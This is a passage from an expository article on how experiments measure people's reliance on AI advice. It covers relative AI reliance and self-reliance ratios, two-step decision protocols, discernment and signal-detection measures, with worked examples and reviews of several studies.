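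Researchers often show participants more wrong advice than the AI would normally give. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, half the verdicts were wrong. This gives a much better estimate of how people respond to wrong advice, but the overall scores no longer apply to the real system. Suppose people reach the right answer 80% of the time when the advice is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. They will score 70% in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, but 77% with a classifier that is right 86% of the time (0.86 × 80 + 0.14 × 60 ≈ 77).

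This correction assumes that people would treat each verdict the same way if the AI made fewer mistakes. They may not, since people who notice a lot of errors tend to follow an AI less.

The AI's accuracy relative to the participants' also matters. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers point out in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* that most studies use an AI that outperforms the people it advises. A researcher who tests several levels of AI accuracy can find out whether people adjust their reliance to match.

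Schemmer and colleagues described the AI to participants in general terms but gave no accuracy figure. When people do not know how accurate an AI is, their reliance depends partly on their existing beliefs about AI, which vary from person to person. But an honest figure is hard to give when the researchers have added wrong verdicts. Telling participants that the AI is 86% accurate would mislead them about the cases in front of them, and telling them 50% on a question with two possible answers would give them no reason to listen to it.

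### Payment, training and feedback

Participants recruited online finish sooner if they accept every AI verdict without reading the explanation. Researchers often pay for correct answers to discourage this. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 for taking part and 12 cents for each correct decision, so someone who raised their score from 9 to 11 out of 16 by reading carefully would earn an extra 24 cents. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against the value of a right answer, and over-rely less when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. An experiment with small rewards may therefore overestimate how often people would accept wrong advice about something that mattered to them.

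Practice trials reduce the risk that participants' first few decisions reflect confusion about the screen. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants two practice reviews with the right answers, then gave no feedback during the 16 that counted. Feedback throughout would let participants learn when the AI tends to fail, so an improvement might come from that experience rather than from the explanation. Leaving feedback out avoids this problem but makes the results less relevant to jobs where people soon find out whether they were right. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over repeated use.

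### Which AI, and which people

To see what researchers do in practice, Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for work published since 2018. They got 729 results and kept 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance through behaviour. Most appeared between 2023 and 2025.

Fifteen of the 22 used a real AI and seven used a simulated one, where the researchers choose the advice. This lets them control exactly how many errors appear and of what type. But if they also write the explanation for a wrong verdict, they decide how easy the error is to spot. An obviously absurd explanation will make people look good at catching errors, whereas a real model's explanation for a wrong verdict might seem reasonable.

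Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and only two used people with expertise in the task or in AI. The average number of participants was about 309, and specialists such as radiologists are hard to recruit in such numbers. Lay people are adequate for some questions, such as whether people notice an explanation. They are less suitable for testing whether an explanation exposes wrong advice, because recognising a bad reason often takes knowledge of the subject. An explanation that is useless to a novice might help a specialist. But specialists also have established routines, and some are reluctant to take advice from a machine, so an explanation might also help them less than it helps novices. About half of the studies acknowledged this kind of limitation.

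### Does deciding first change the decision?

The main objection to the two-step protocol is that it alters the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, and answering alone first makes people think about the case before they see the advice. Some designers deliberately make people think first to reduce over-reliance. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) warns that asking for a decision before showing the advice may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

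Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red flag. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing the output and could then revise them. The right answers were the majority view of 10 to 13 other expert assessments.

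| | Advice shown at once | Advice shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

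Radiologists who decided first followed the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in the table look small partly because most findings were absent. Someone who marked every finding as absent would have been correct about 93% of the time, so the groups had little room to differ in overall agreement.

The effect is clearer near the 60% threshold. When the AI's confidence was just too low for a flag, radiologists who saw its output immediately marked 20% of the findings as present. Just above the threshold, where the flag appeared, they marked 48%. Among radiologists who decided before seeing it, the share rose only from 25% to 40%.

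After seeing the advice, the eight radiologists in the two-step group changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses. Fogliato and colleagues put this at 5% of the cases in which the AI disagreed with the radiologists. In 47 of the changes, a radiologist accepted a flagged finding that they had not marked at first. The AI flagged about 11% of all findings, or roughly 1,160 of this group's decisions, so those changes raised the share of flagged findings they marked by about four percentage points, from 61% to 65%. The other group, which saw the advice with the X-ray, marked 71%. If both groups would have marked the same share without the AI, showing the advice at once raised that share by about ten points, and the two-step protocol captured less than half of that effect.

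That estimate is rough, because the groups were small and contained different people. Fogliato and colleagues calculated beforehand that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the kind of difference they expected, and they used a looser threshold for statistical significance than usual (p < 0.1). By that standard, the first two differences in the table are significant (p = 0.04 and 0.07), but the difference in usefulness is not (p = 0.11). The effect also came mainly from less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the groups marked it almost equally often (67% and 65%).

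Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's advice worked about as fast as those who saw it at once. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual times varied widely. Radiologists who saw the advice at once may have considered it more carefully. When they marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 11% of cases, compared with 6% in the other group. The gap in how useful the groups found the AI grew during the experiment, from under ten points in the first five images to as much as 30 in the last five, so a shorter experiment might have missed it.

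Evidence from lay people is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which deciding first slightly improved predictions, and an earlier experiment of their own that found no difference. They also cite work in which people who decided first relied less on wrong advice.

A two-step experiment can still compare two explanations fairly, because both groups decide before seeing the advice. It predicts much less reliably how often people will follow advice in a workplace where the advice appears immediately. It may also underestimate the effect of an explanation that would have shaped how people first looked at the case.

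### Measuring reliance without a first decision

If a product will show its advice immediately, a one-step experiment reproduces that situation better. To estimate what its participants would have decided alone, researchers can give the same cases to a separate group without advice. Let *u* be the share of people who are right without advice, and *v* the share who are right when they see correct advice. If correct advice never makes anyone abandon a right answer, then among people who would have been wrong, the share who accept the advice is

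α = (v − u) / (1 − u).

For example, if 60% of people are right alone and 72% are right with correct advice, the advice has persuaded 30% of those who would have been wrong (α = 0.12/0.40 = 0.30). If wrong advice on a question with two answers reduces the share who are right from 60% to 45%, it has persuaded 25% of those who would have been right (0.15/0.60 = 0.25). People here follow correct advice only slightly more readily than wrong advice.

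The calculation needs two comparable groups, which researchers can create by random assignment. The result is an average for the whole group, so it cannot identify which people changed their minds. The assumption fails if some people reject correct answers because an AI proposed them, and those rejections will hide part of the acceptance by others.

A cognitive model can refine the estimate for each person and each case. In one such model, the researchers use decisions made without AI to estimate each person's ability and each case's difficulty. They then calculate the probability that a given person would have been right on a given case, and this probability replaces *u* in the formula. Finally, they infer α from the decisions people make with advice.

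To test the model, its developers asked people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, chair and aeroplane. Sixty people did the one-step version, alternating between 48 photographs with AI advice and 16 without, and another 75 did the two-step version. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, whose accuracy was below, near or above the human average.

| Classifier's accuracy | Final accuracy, one-step | Final accuracy, two-step |
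|---|---|---|
| Below the human average | 57% | 56% |
| Near the human average | 62% | 61% |
| Above the human average | 68% | 65% |

The developers found no evidence that the protocol affected accuracy. The reliance that the model inferred from the one-step data followed the same pattern as the switching they observed in the two-step data, although the exact rates differed somewhat. In both, people accepted advice more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the classifier was more accurate.

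These results are more reassuring about the two-step protocol than the radiologists' results, but the task was easier to learn from. Most people know what a dog looks like, and participants saw the right answer after every photograph. They could therefore learn how much to rely on the AI in either version, which may have outweighed any effect of deciding first.

In the model, α can vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the classifier, but not with whether the advice is right, which is a limitation for research on explanations. If an explanation helped people reject wrong advice that the AI had given with high confidence, the model would average that success with their responses to equally confident right advice. Researchers could estimate separate values of α for right and wrong advice, but they would need more data.

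*Mix and Match*, a later paper, tries to capture differences between people by treating a population as a mixture of decision-maker types, each with its own way of relying on AI. It infers the types from limited data on AI-assisted decisions.

Most researchers who study appropriate reliance still ask for a first decision. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used a protocol with two or more steps and four used a one-step protocol, so at least two used both. These proportions partly reflect how Raees and Papangelis chose the studies. They excluded work that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and ten of the studies they kept calculated relative AI reliance, which requires a first decision.

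## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues calculate two ratios from a two-step experiment. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people adopt correct advice when their own first answer was wrong. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

### Eight possible outcomes

Two decisions and a piece of advice, each either right or wrong, can combine in eight ways.

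| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional name | Schemmer and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) |
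| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – |

The names that Raees and Papangelis call traditional depend only on the advice and the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues also consider the person's first decision, and they name only the four outcomes in which that decision differs from the advice. In the other four, the person and the AI agree from the start if the question has only two possible answers.

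Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice, for two reasons. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If they abandon it, they have followed neither. Schemmer and colleagues regard a right final answer that follows a wrong first answer and wrong advice as collaboration, not reliance. They accept that such cases affect complementary performance but do not try to measure them.

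This is a drawback for research on explanations. Suppose a person and a classifier both call a genuine review fake, and the explanation highlights the words "the" and "is". The person may find this so unconvincing that they reread the review and change their mind. The explanation has helped them correct a mistake, but their RAIR and RSR stay the same.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares these names with a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, who keep all eight outcomes and label each as beneficial or detrimental. When someone gives up a wrong answer for right advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance". Comparing over-reliance figures from different papers therefore requires checking which outcomes each figure includes.

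### The formulas and the plot

In words, the two ratios are:

RAIR = (cases of correct AI reliance) / (cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right)

RSR = (cases of correct self-reliance) / (cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong)

For example, a participant's first answer is wrong on four reviews that the classifier labels correctly, and they switch to the classifier's label on three. Their RAIR is 3/4 = 0.75. On five other reviews, their first answer is right and the classifier's label is wrong, and they keep their answer on three. Their RSR is 3/5 = 0.60.

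Schemmer and colleagues write the same ratios as sums over all cases *i*:

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

Here CAIRᵢ is 1 if case *i* is one of correct AI reliance and 0 otherwise, and CSRᵢ is the equivalent for correct self-reliance. The denominators are easy to misread because they count fewer cases than their names suggest. CA stands for "correct AI advice", but CAᵢ is 1 only if the advice was correct and the person's first answer was wrong. IA stands for "incorrect AI advice", but it counts only cases in which the advice was incorrect and the first answer was right.

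Schemmer and colleagues expected explanations to affect the two ratios differently. To raise RAIR, people usually have to learn something from the explanation, because their own first answer was wrong. They give the example of a child who has only seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. The AI labels the animal a dog and highlights part of the picture, and the child realises that it has a dog's face and that dogs can be small. To raise RSR, an explanation has to help people who already have the right answer see that the AI's advice is wrong.

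Schemmer and colleagues plot RAIR on the horizontal axis and RSR on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, so each participant or group is a point in a square. Someone who always takes the AI's side in a disagreement is at the bottom right, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does is at the top left. Someone who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin ends up near the centre. The ideal is at the top right, where a person adopts all the right advice and resists all the wrong advice. They expect this ideal to remain theoretical because some AI errors are random.

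A high RAIR alone doesn't show appropriate reliance, because people can reach 1 by accepting all of the AI's advice. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR, so at least one reported RAIR without the RSR needed to interpret it.

The two ratios leave out some disagreements when a question has more than two possible answers. If a photograph shows a fox, but a person says it shows a dog and the AI says it shows a cat, both are wrong, so the case counts towards neither ratio. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead defines over-reliance as the share of disagreements with wrong advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer, and under-reliance as the share of disagreements with right advice in which the person does not. With yes-or-no questions, these rates equal 1 − RSR and 1 − RAIR. With more options, the over-reliance rate also includes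 people who exchange one wrong answer for another.

### An example with 100 cases

In this invented example, a person decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI.

| | Person first right | Person first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 60 | 20 |
| **AI wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Of 100 cases, the AI alone gets 80 right and the person alone gets 70. They disagree on 30, of which the AI is right on 20 and the person on 10. When the AI agrees with the person's answer, the person always keeps it. So whatever explanation they see, they end up right on the 60 cases where both are right and wrong on the 10 where both are wrong.

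The person could see the advice alone, with a persuasive explanation, or with a checkable explanation whose flaws are easier to spot when the advice is wrong.

| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| RSR | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Right advice adopted (of 20) | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Right first answers kept (of 10) | 7 | 4 | 8 |
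| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 77 | 80 | 82 |

The totals include the 60 cases that both initially got right. For example, the total for the persuasive explanation is 60 + 16 + 4 = 80.

The persuasive explanation raises the score by three, but the person now gives up six of their ten right answers when the AI contradicts them, compared with three when they saw the advice alone. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss this. The score rises only because the AI is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. The checkable explanation improves both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

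Researchers often report other measures of behaviour alongside RAIR and RSR. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both and adds three others. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Accuracy with initial disagreement is the share of initial disagreements in which the final decision is right.

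| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 83% | 92% | 86% |
| Switch fraction | 43% | 73% | 53% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 57% | 67% | 73% |

The persuasive explanation ranks first on agreement and switching because both measures count accepting correct and incorrect advice the same. The checkable explanation ranks first on accuracy with initial disagreement, but this measure is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of cases behind each. The persuasive explanation therefore raises this accuracy by ten points even though RSR falls by thirty.

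Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios, for which Casolin and colleagues give the formulas. If *N* is the number of cases, *x* the number of right first answers that people abandon for wrong advice, and *y* the number they keep, then

automation bias = [*x* / (*N* − *x*)] × [(*N* − *y*) / *y*].

A value above 1 means that people follow wrong advice more often than they reject it. In the example, the ratio is 0.41 for advice alone (*x* = 3, *y* = 7), 1.53 for the persuasive explanation (*x* = 6, *y* = 4) and 0.23 for the checkable one (*x* = 2, *y* = 8). A matching ratio measures how often people keep a wrong answer despite right advice. The conclusions are the same as with RSR, but because *N* includes the initial agreements, adding easy cases that everyone gets right changes the result slightly. RSR is also easier to explain to a hospital manager.

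### When the pair beats both the person and the AI

Schemmer and colleagues derive a condition for complementary performance from relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), but the condition compares the human-AI team's performance only with the AI's, not with the person's alone.

Let *B* be the number of cases that both get right at first, *A* the number that only the AI gets right, and *H* the number that only the person gets right. If initial agreements stay unchanged, the numbers of correct decisions are:

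- AI alone: *B* + *A*
- person alone: *B* + *H*
- person with AI: *B* + RAIR × *A* + RSR × *H*

The pair beats the AI if *B* + RAIR × *A* + RSR × *H* > *B* + *A*. Subtracting *B* and RAIR × *A* from both sides leaves

RSR × *H* > (1 − RAIR) × *A*.

Schemmer and colleagues' formula has the number of wrong pieces of advice that the person overrules on the left and the number of correct pieces that they overrule on the right.

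The pair beats the person if *B* + RAIR × *A* + RSR × *H* > *B* + *H*, which becomes

RAIR × *A* > (1 − RSR) × *H*.

Here, the number of the person's mistakes that the advice corrects must exceed the number of right answers that it talks them out of.

| | Wrong advice overruled | Right advice overruled | Beats the AI (80)? | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | Beats the person (70)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
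| Advice alone | 7 | 10 | No | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Persuasive explanation | 4 | 4 | No, equal | 16 | 6 | Yes |
| Checkable explanation | 8 | 6 | Yes | 14 | 2 | Yes |

Only the checkable explanation produces complementary performance. With the persuasive explanation, the person overrules the AI eight times, four times rightly and four times wrongly, so they get as many of the 100 decisions right as the AI would have alone.

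Both conditions can be combined into one:

RAIR × *A* + RSR × *H* > max(*A*, *H*).

If the AI is better than the person, *A* is larger than *H*, and a pair that beats the AI also beats the person, so Schemmer and colleagues' formula is sufficient. It is not sufficient when the person is better. Suppose the numbers in the example are reversed, so that only the AI is right on 10 cases and only the person on 20. The person alone now scores 80 and the AI alone 70. With the persuasive explanation, the pair scores 60 + 8 + 8 = 76. This satisfies the formula, because the person overrules eight wrong pieces of advice and only two right ones, but the person would have scored higher by ignoring the AI. Schemmer and colleagues' general definition of complementary performance avoids this problem because it includes the comparison with the person alone.

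Schemmer and colleagues note in a footnote that their formula assumes people keep every answer that initially agreed with the AI's. If an explanation leads people to change some of these answers, the left-hand side of the combined condition must also include the number of shared mistakes they correct minus the number of shared right answers they change to wrong ones. With the persuasive explanation in the original example, correcting one shared mistake would be enough to beat the AI.

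The combined condition also shows how hard it is to improve on a very accurate AI. Even if people resist all wrong advice (RSR = 1), their RAIR must be above 1 − *H*/*A*, which is 0.50 in the example. In the earlier hypothetical set of 100 hotel reviews, the classifier scores 86 and the person 55. Only the classifier is right on 38 reviews and only the person on seven, so RAIR would have to be above 0.81. People who can hardly tell fake reviews from genuine ones would need to accept more than four out of five correct suggestions to change their answer, and reject all the wrong ones.

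The same RAIR and RSR can therefore accompany improved decisions in one setting and worsened decisions in another. Schöffer et al. (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue for separating reliance from decision quality for this kind of reason, and formalise how one depends on the other. If a paper reports the two ratios without the number of cases behind each, readers cannot work out whether people decided better.

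### Degree of appropriateness and target level

According to Schemmer and colleagues, earlier researchers used "appropriate reliance" sometimes for a quantity that can be higher or lower and sometimes for a state that people either reach or do not. To separate the two, Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of ratios the *appropriateness of reliance*, which is a matter of degree, and reserve *appropriate reliance* for a target level.

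The target depends on the system's purpose. Schemmer and colleagues choose complementary performance but also allow for legal and ethical targets. A hospital, for example, might insist that wrong advice should almost never make a doctor abandon a correct diagnosis. It could require an RSR of at least 0.95 and accept a lower RAIR, even if the doctors then made more mistakes overall.

A target is necessary because the two ratios often fail to rank explanations. In the 100-case example, the checkable explanation is better than advice alone because it raises both ratios. The persuasive explanation has a higher RAIR than the checkable one but a lower RSR, so which is better depends on what people want from the system. If they want the most correct decisions, it depends on the mix of cases. With the persuasive explanation, people adopt another 10% of the available corrections but give up another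 40% of their own right answers, so they make more correct decisions only when *A* is more than four times *H*. In the set of hotel reviews, *A* is more than five times *H*, so the persuasive explanation would give about 81 correct decisions and the checkable one about 80.

A pass mark, however, does not show improvements that fall short of it. If a new display raised RAIR from 0.50 to 0.60 in the example and left RSR at 0.70, the person would make two more correct decisions, but their total of 79 would still be below the AI's 80. The degree of appropriate reliance is therefore more useful to researchers comparing explanations, although an organisation deciding whether to use a system at all needs a target.

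### The original experiment

Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people for their hotel-review experiment through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and excluded one who failed a check. Of the remaining 199, 100 saw the classifier's predictions alone and 99 saw them with highlighting generated by LIME.

Each participant judged 16 reviews, four from each combination of true label and predicted label, such as fake reviews that were classified as genuine. Each group of four had two positive and two negative reviews. This sampling reduced the classifier's accuracy from 86% to exactly 50% on the reviews that participants saw.

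| | Verdict alone | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| Average trust, 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People in both groups mostly kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that the two-step protocol contributed to the low RAIR.

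RAIR was nine points higher with highlighted words (p = 0.05). RSR was about two points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). The same team had seen signs of a fall in RSR in a smaller pretest but did not confirm it in this larger sample. The rise in RAIR could reflect better judgement or only a greater willingness to accept advice.

Both estimates are imprecise. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 19 points for the increase in RAIR. For RSR, the interval is from a ten-point fall to a five-point rise, so the experiment cannot exclude a loss of self-reliance about as large as the gain in AI reliance. One reason for the imprecision is that each person's ratios are based on very few cases. Participants who are right about half the time will disagree with about four of the AI's eight right verdicts and four of its eight wrong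 ones, so changing one decision moves a ratio by 25 points.

Each participant's ratios are also based on a different set of reviews, because their own first answers determine which reviews count. Someone who is good at spotting fakes will be wrong mainly on the hardest reviews, so their RAIR measures how they respond to advice on those. A less able participant's RAIR includes many easier ones. Random assignment evens out this difference between the groups on average, but the difference makes comparisons between individuals, or between novices and experts, much harder to interpret.

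Accuracy rose by 2.45 points after people saw advice with highlighted words and fell by 1.56 points after they saw advice without highlighting. The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.02), but the groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The group with highlighting had a lower starting score, which accounts for more than one and a half of the four points between the two changes.

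Neither group reached complementary performance. People who saw only the classifier's verdict did worse than they had unaided. Those who also saw highlighted words scored higher than both the classifier and their own first answers, but Schemmer and colleagues did not count this because the improvement over the first answers was not statistically significant. Their formula also gives the wrong result in this experiment. It tests only whether the final score is higher than the AI's, and the group without highlighting met that condition with 53.94% against the classifier's 50%, even though the advice had slightly lowered the group's accuracy.

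If people responded the same way to the hypothetical set of 100 reviews, where the classifier is right on 86, they would make about 64 correct decisions without highlighting and 68 with it. The highlighting would still be useful, but they would do far better by accepting every verdict from the classifier.

### Trust in the original experiment and in a close repeat

Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected any effect the highlighting had on RAIR. Among individuals, however, those who trusted the classifier more tended to accept its corrections more often (higher RAIR) and resist its mistakes less often (lower RSR), with p < 0.01 for both associations.

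The paper describes the coefficients, 0.06 for RAIR and −0.05 for RSR, as standardized, which would make them very small. They are probably in raw units, because the same analysis gives −0.04 for the effect of explanations on trust and −0.03 for their effect on RSR, which are close to the raw differences between the groups. If so, each extra point of trust on the seven-point scale was associated with a RAIR about six percentage points higher and an RSR about five points lower. Participants answered the trust questions after judging the reviews, so trust may have led them to follow the classifier, but following it may also have increased their trust. Schemmer and colleagues also analysed changes in people's confidence, but their table and text are inconsistent about which group's confidence rose more.

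Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used the same collection of reviews, a similar screen and another classifier with 86% accuracy, and again made half the verdicts wrong. They analysed judgements from 302 people, who each saw 24 reviews. Among those with no time limit or penalty for mistakes, RAIR was lower with LIME highlighting than with no explanation, the reverse of the original result. Haduong and Smith suggest that the highlighting made the advice less believable because it marked words such as "is" as signs of a genuine review, while many participants were looking for typos and odd punctuation.

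The associations of RAIR and RSR with trust were also reversed. People who trusted the AI more had lower RAIR and higher RSR, as if trust made them less inclined to follow it. This is hard to explain, and Haduong and Smith had predicted the opposite.

Neither experiment is conclusive. Haduong and Smith found no clear effect of explanations on RAIR in their statistical model. Their participants each judged only eight reviews under each type of pressure, which leaves about two cases for each ratio, half as many as in the original experiment. Their experiment also differed from the original in using only positive reviews and in paying 50 US cents for a right answer instead of 12 euro cents.

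Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), which used a different task, had high RAIR and low RSR, the opposite of Schemmer and colleagues' reviewers. Their RSR tended to be even lower when the stakes were higher. When participants took longer over a decision, they were more likely to keep their own answer over conflicting advice, whether the answer or the advice was right.

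## Telling better judgement from greater willingness to accept

People with a high RAIR and a low RSR may just be quick to follow advice, and those with the opposite pattern may just be stubborn. To find out whether an explanation has improved people's judgement, researchers have to distinguish between *discernment* (the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice) and *willingness to accept* (the tendency to follow advice whether or not it is correct).

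### Following advice at random

Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions and, whenever they disagree with the AI, switches to its answer at random with probability *p*. When the AI is right, they switch in a share *p* of the disagreements, so their RAIR is *p*. When the AI is wrong, they switch just as often and keep their own right answer the rest of the time, so their RSR is 1 − *p*. The two ratios always add up to 1. If a display makes this person switch in 80% of disagreements instead of 30%, their RAIR rises from 0.30 to 0.80 and their RSR falls from 0.70 to 0.20, but they are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

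Only a sum above 1 therefore shows discernment:

discernment index = RAIR + RSR − 1

The index is also the rate at which people switch to right advice minus the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. It is 1 for someone who always tells the two apart, 0 for someone who guesses, and negative for someone who switches more readily when the AI is wrong. Medical statisticians judge diagnostic tests with the same calculation, which they call Youden's index.

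In the 100-case example, the index is 0.20 for advice alone, 0.20 for the persuasive explanation and 0.50 for the checkable one. The persuasive explanation raised the number of correct decisions from 77 to 80, but on this measure it did not improve discernment.

More common measures do not show this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported final accuracy, eight the agreement fraction, eight the switch fraction and five accuracy after an initial disagreement. All four measures depend on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. Suppose the AI in the example is weaker, so that only the AI is right on 10 cases and only the person on 20, but people respond to right and wrong advice as before.

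| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment index, either AI | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Agreement fraction, stronger AI | 83% | 92% | 86% |
| Agreement fraction, weaker AI | 81% | 90% | 81% |
| Switch fraction, stronger AI | 43% | 73% | 53% |
| Switch fraction, weaker AI | 37% | 67% | 37% |
| Accuracy after disagreement, stronger AI | 57% | 67% | 73% |
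| Accuracy after disagreement, weaker AI | 63% | 53% | 77% |
| Final accuracy, stronger AI | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| Final accuracy, weaker AI | 79% | 76% | 83% |

The persuasive explanation drops from second place to last on both accuracy measures, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

A little algebra shows how much of an improvement comes from each source. Let *w* be the average of the two switching rates (for right and for wrong advice) and *D* the discernment index. As before, *A* is the number of cases that only the AI gets right at first, and *H* the number that only the person gets right. The number of disagreements that end in a correct decision is then

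*H* + *w*(*A* − *H*) + *D*(*A* + *H*)/2.

Someone who never switches gets *H* right. The second term is the effect of willingness to accept, which helps if the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts if it is less accurate. The third term is the effect of discernment, which helps in either case. The persuasive explanation raises *w* from 0.40 to 0.70, which adds three correct decisions with the stronger AI and removes three with the weaker one. The checkable explanation adds five with the stronger AI, of which 4.5 come from discernment.

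### Accuracy without better judgement

Schöffer et al. make a similar point about one-step experiments, where people see the advice immediately. Their framework covers yes-or-no decisions with an AI that does better than chance. People can *adhere* to advice or *override* it, and either choice can be right or wrong. With each outcome expressed as a share of all cases,

AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overrides

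final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides.

People improve on the AI only if they make more correct overrides than wrong ones, and the rate of overriding limits how much difference they can make. If the AI is right 80% of the time and people override 10% of its advice, their accuracy must be between 70% and 90%. If they choose at random which advice to override, it will be 74%. At an override rate of 30%, choosing at random gives 62%, so an explanation that reduced the rate from 30% to 10% would raise accuracy by 12 points even if people still chose at random. Schöffer et al. therefore want researchers to examine reliance and accuracy together, since two interventions can have the same effect on accuracy even if one increases overriding and the other reduces it.

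Without a first decision, however, their framework cannot separate discernment from people's own skill at the task. In the original 100-case example, someone who ignores the AI still matches 75% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which looks like an ability to recognise good advice. The discernment index avoids this problem by using only cases where the person's first decision disagrees with the AI, so it needs that decision or an estimate of it.

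### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory is a standard way in psychology to separate discernment from willingness to accept. Applied to advice, it assumes that a person who disagrees with the AI forms an impression of how credible its advice is. Correct advice tends to seem more credible than incorrect advice, but some incorrect advice seems more credible than some correct advice. The person accepts any advice whose apparent credibility is above some threshold.

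*Sensitivity*, written d', is the distance between the average impressions that correct and incorrect advice make, measured in standard deviations. *Bias*, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the person is reluctant to accept advice, and a negative c means that they accept it readily. The calculation treats RAIR as the *hit rate* and 1 − RSR as the *false-alarm rate*:

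d' = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

c = −½ [z(RAIR) + z(1 − RSR)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

| | Sensitivity (d') | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Persuasive explanation | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Checkable explanation | 1.37 | 0.16 |

The persuasive explanation mainly changes the bias, and the checkable one mainly changes the sensitivity. But d' is slightly higher with the persuasive explanation than with advice alone, although the discernment index is the same. Under the signal detection model, the index falls as a person approaches accepting all advice, even if their d' stays the same. With a d' of 1.37 and a RAIR of 0.98, for example, RSR would be about 0.25 and the index only 0.23. The index may therefore understate the discernment of people who are very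 willing or very reluctant to accept advice. However, d' depends on the assumption that impressions of correct and incorrect advice follow normal curves of equal width, which is hard to check with a handful of disagreements per person.

The best level of bias depends on the AI. In this model, a person makes the greatest number of correct decisions when c equals ln(*H*/*A*)/d'. With the stronger AI and a d' of 0.52, the best c is about −1.3, which means accepting 94% of the right advice and 86% of the wrong advice. People who can barely tell good advice from bad should therefore accept nearly all advice from an AI that is better than they are. An explanation that leads them to do so is useful even though it doesn't help them judge the advice better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* takes this into account by measuring reliance in payoffs instead of acceptance rates.

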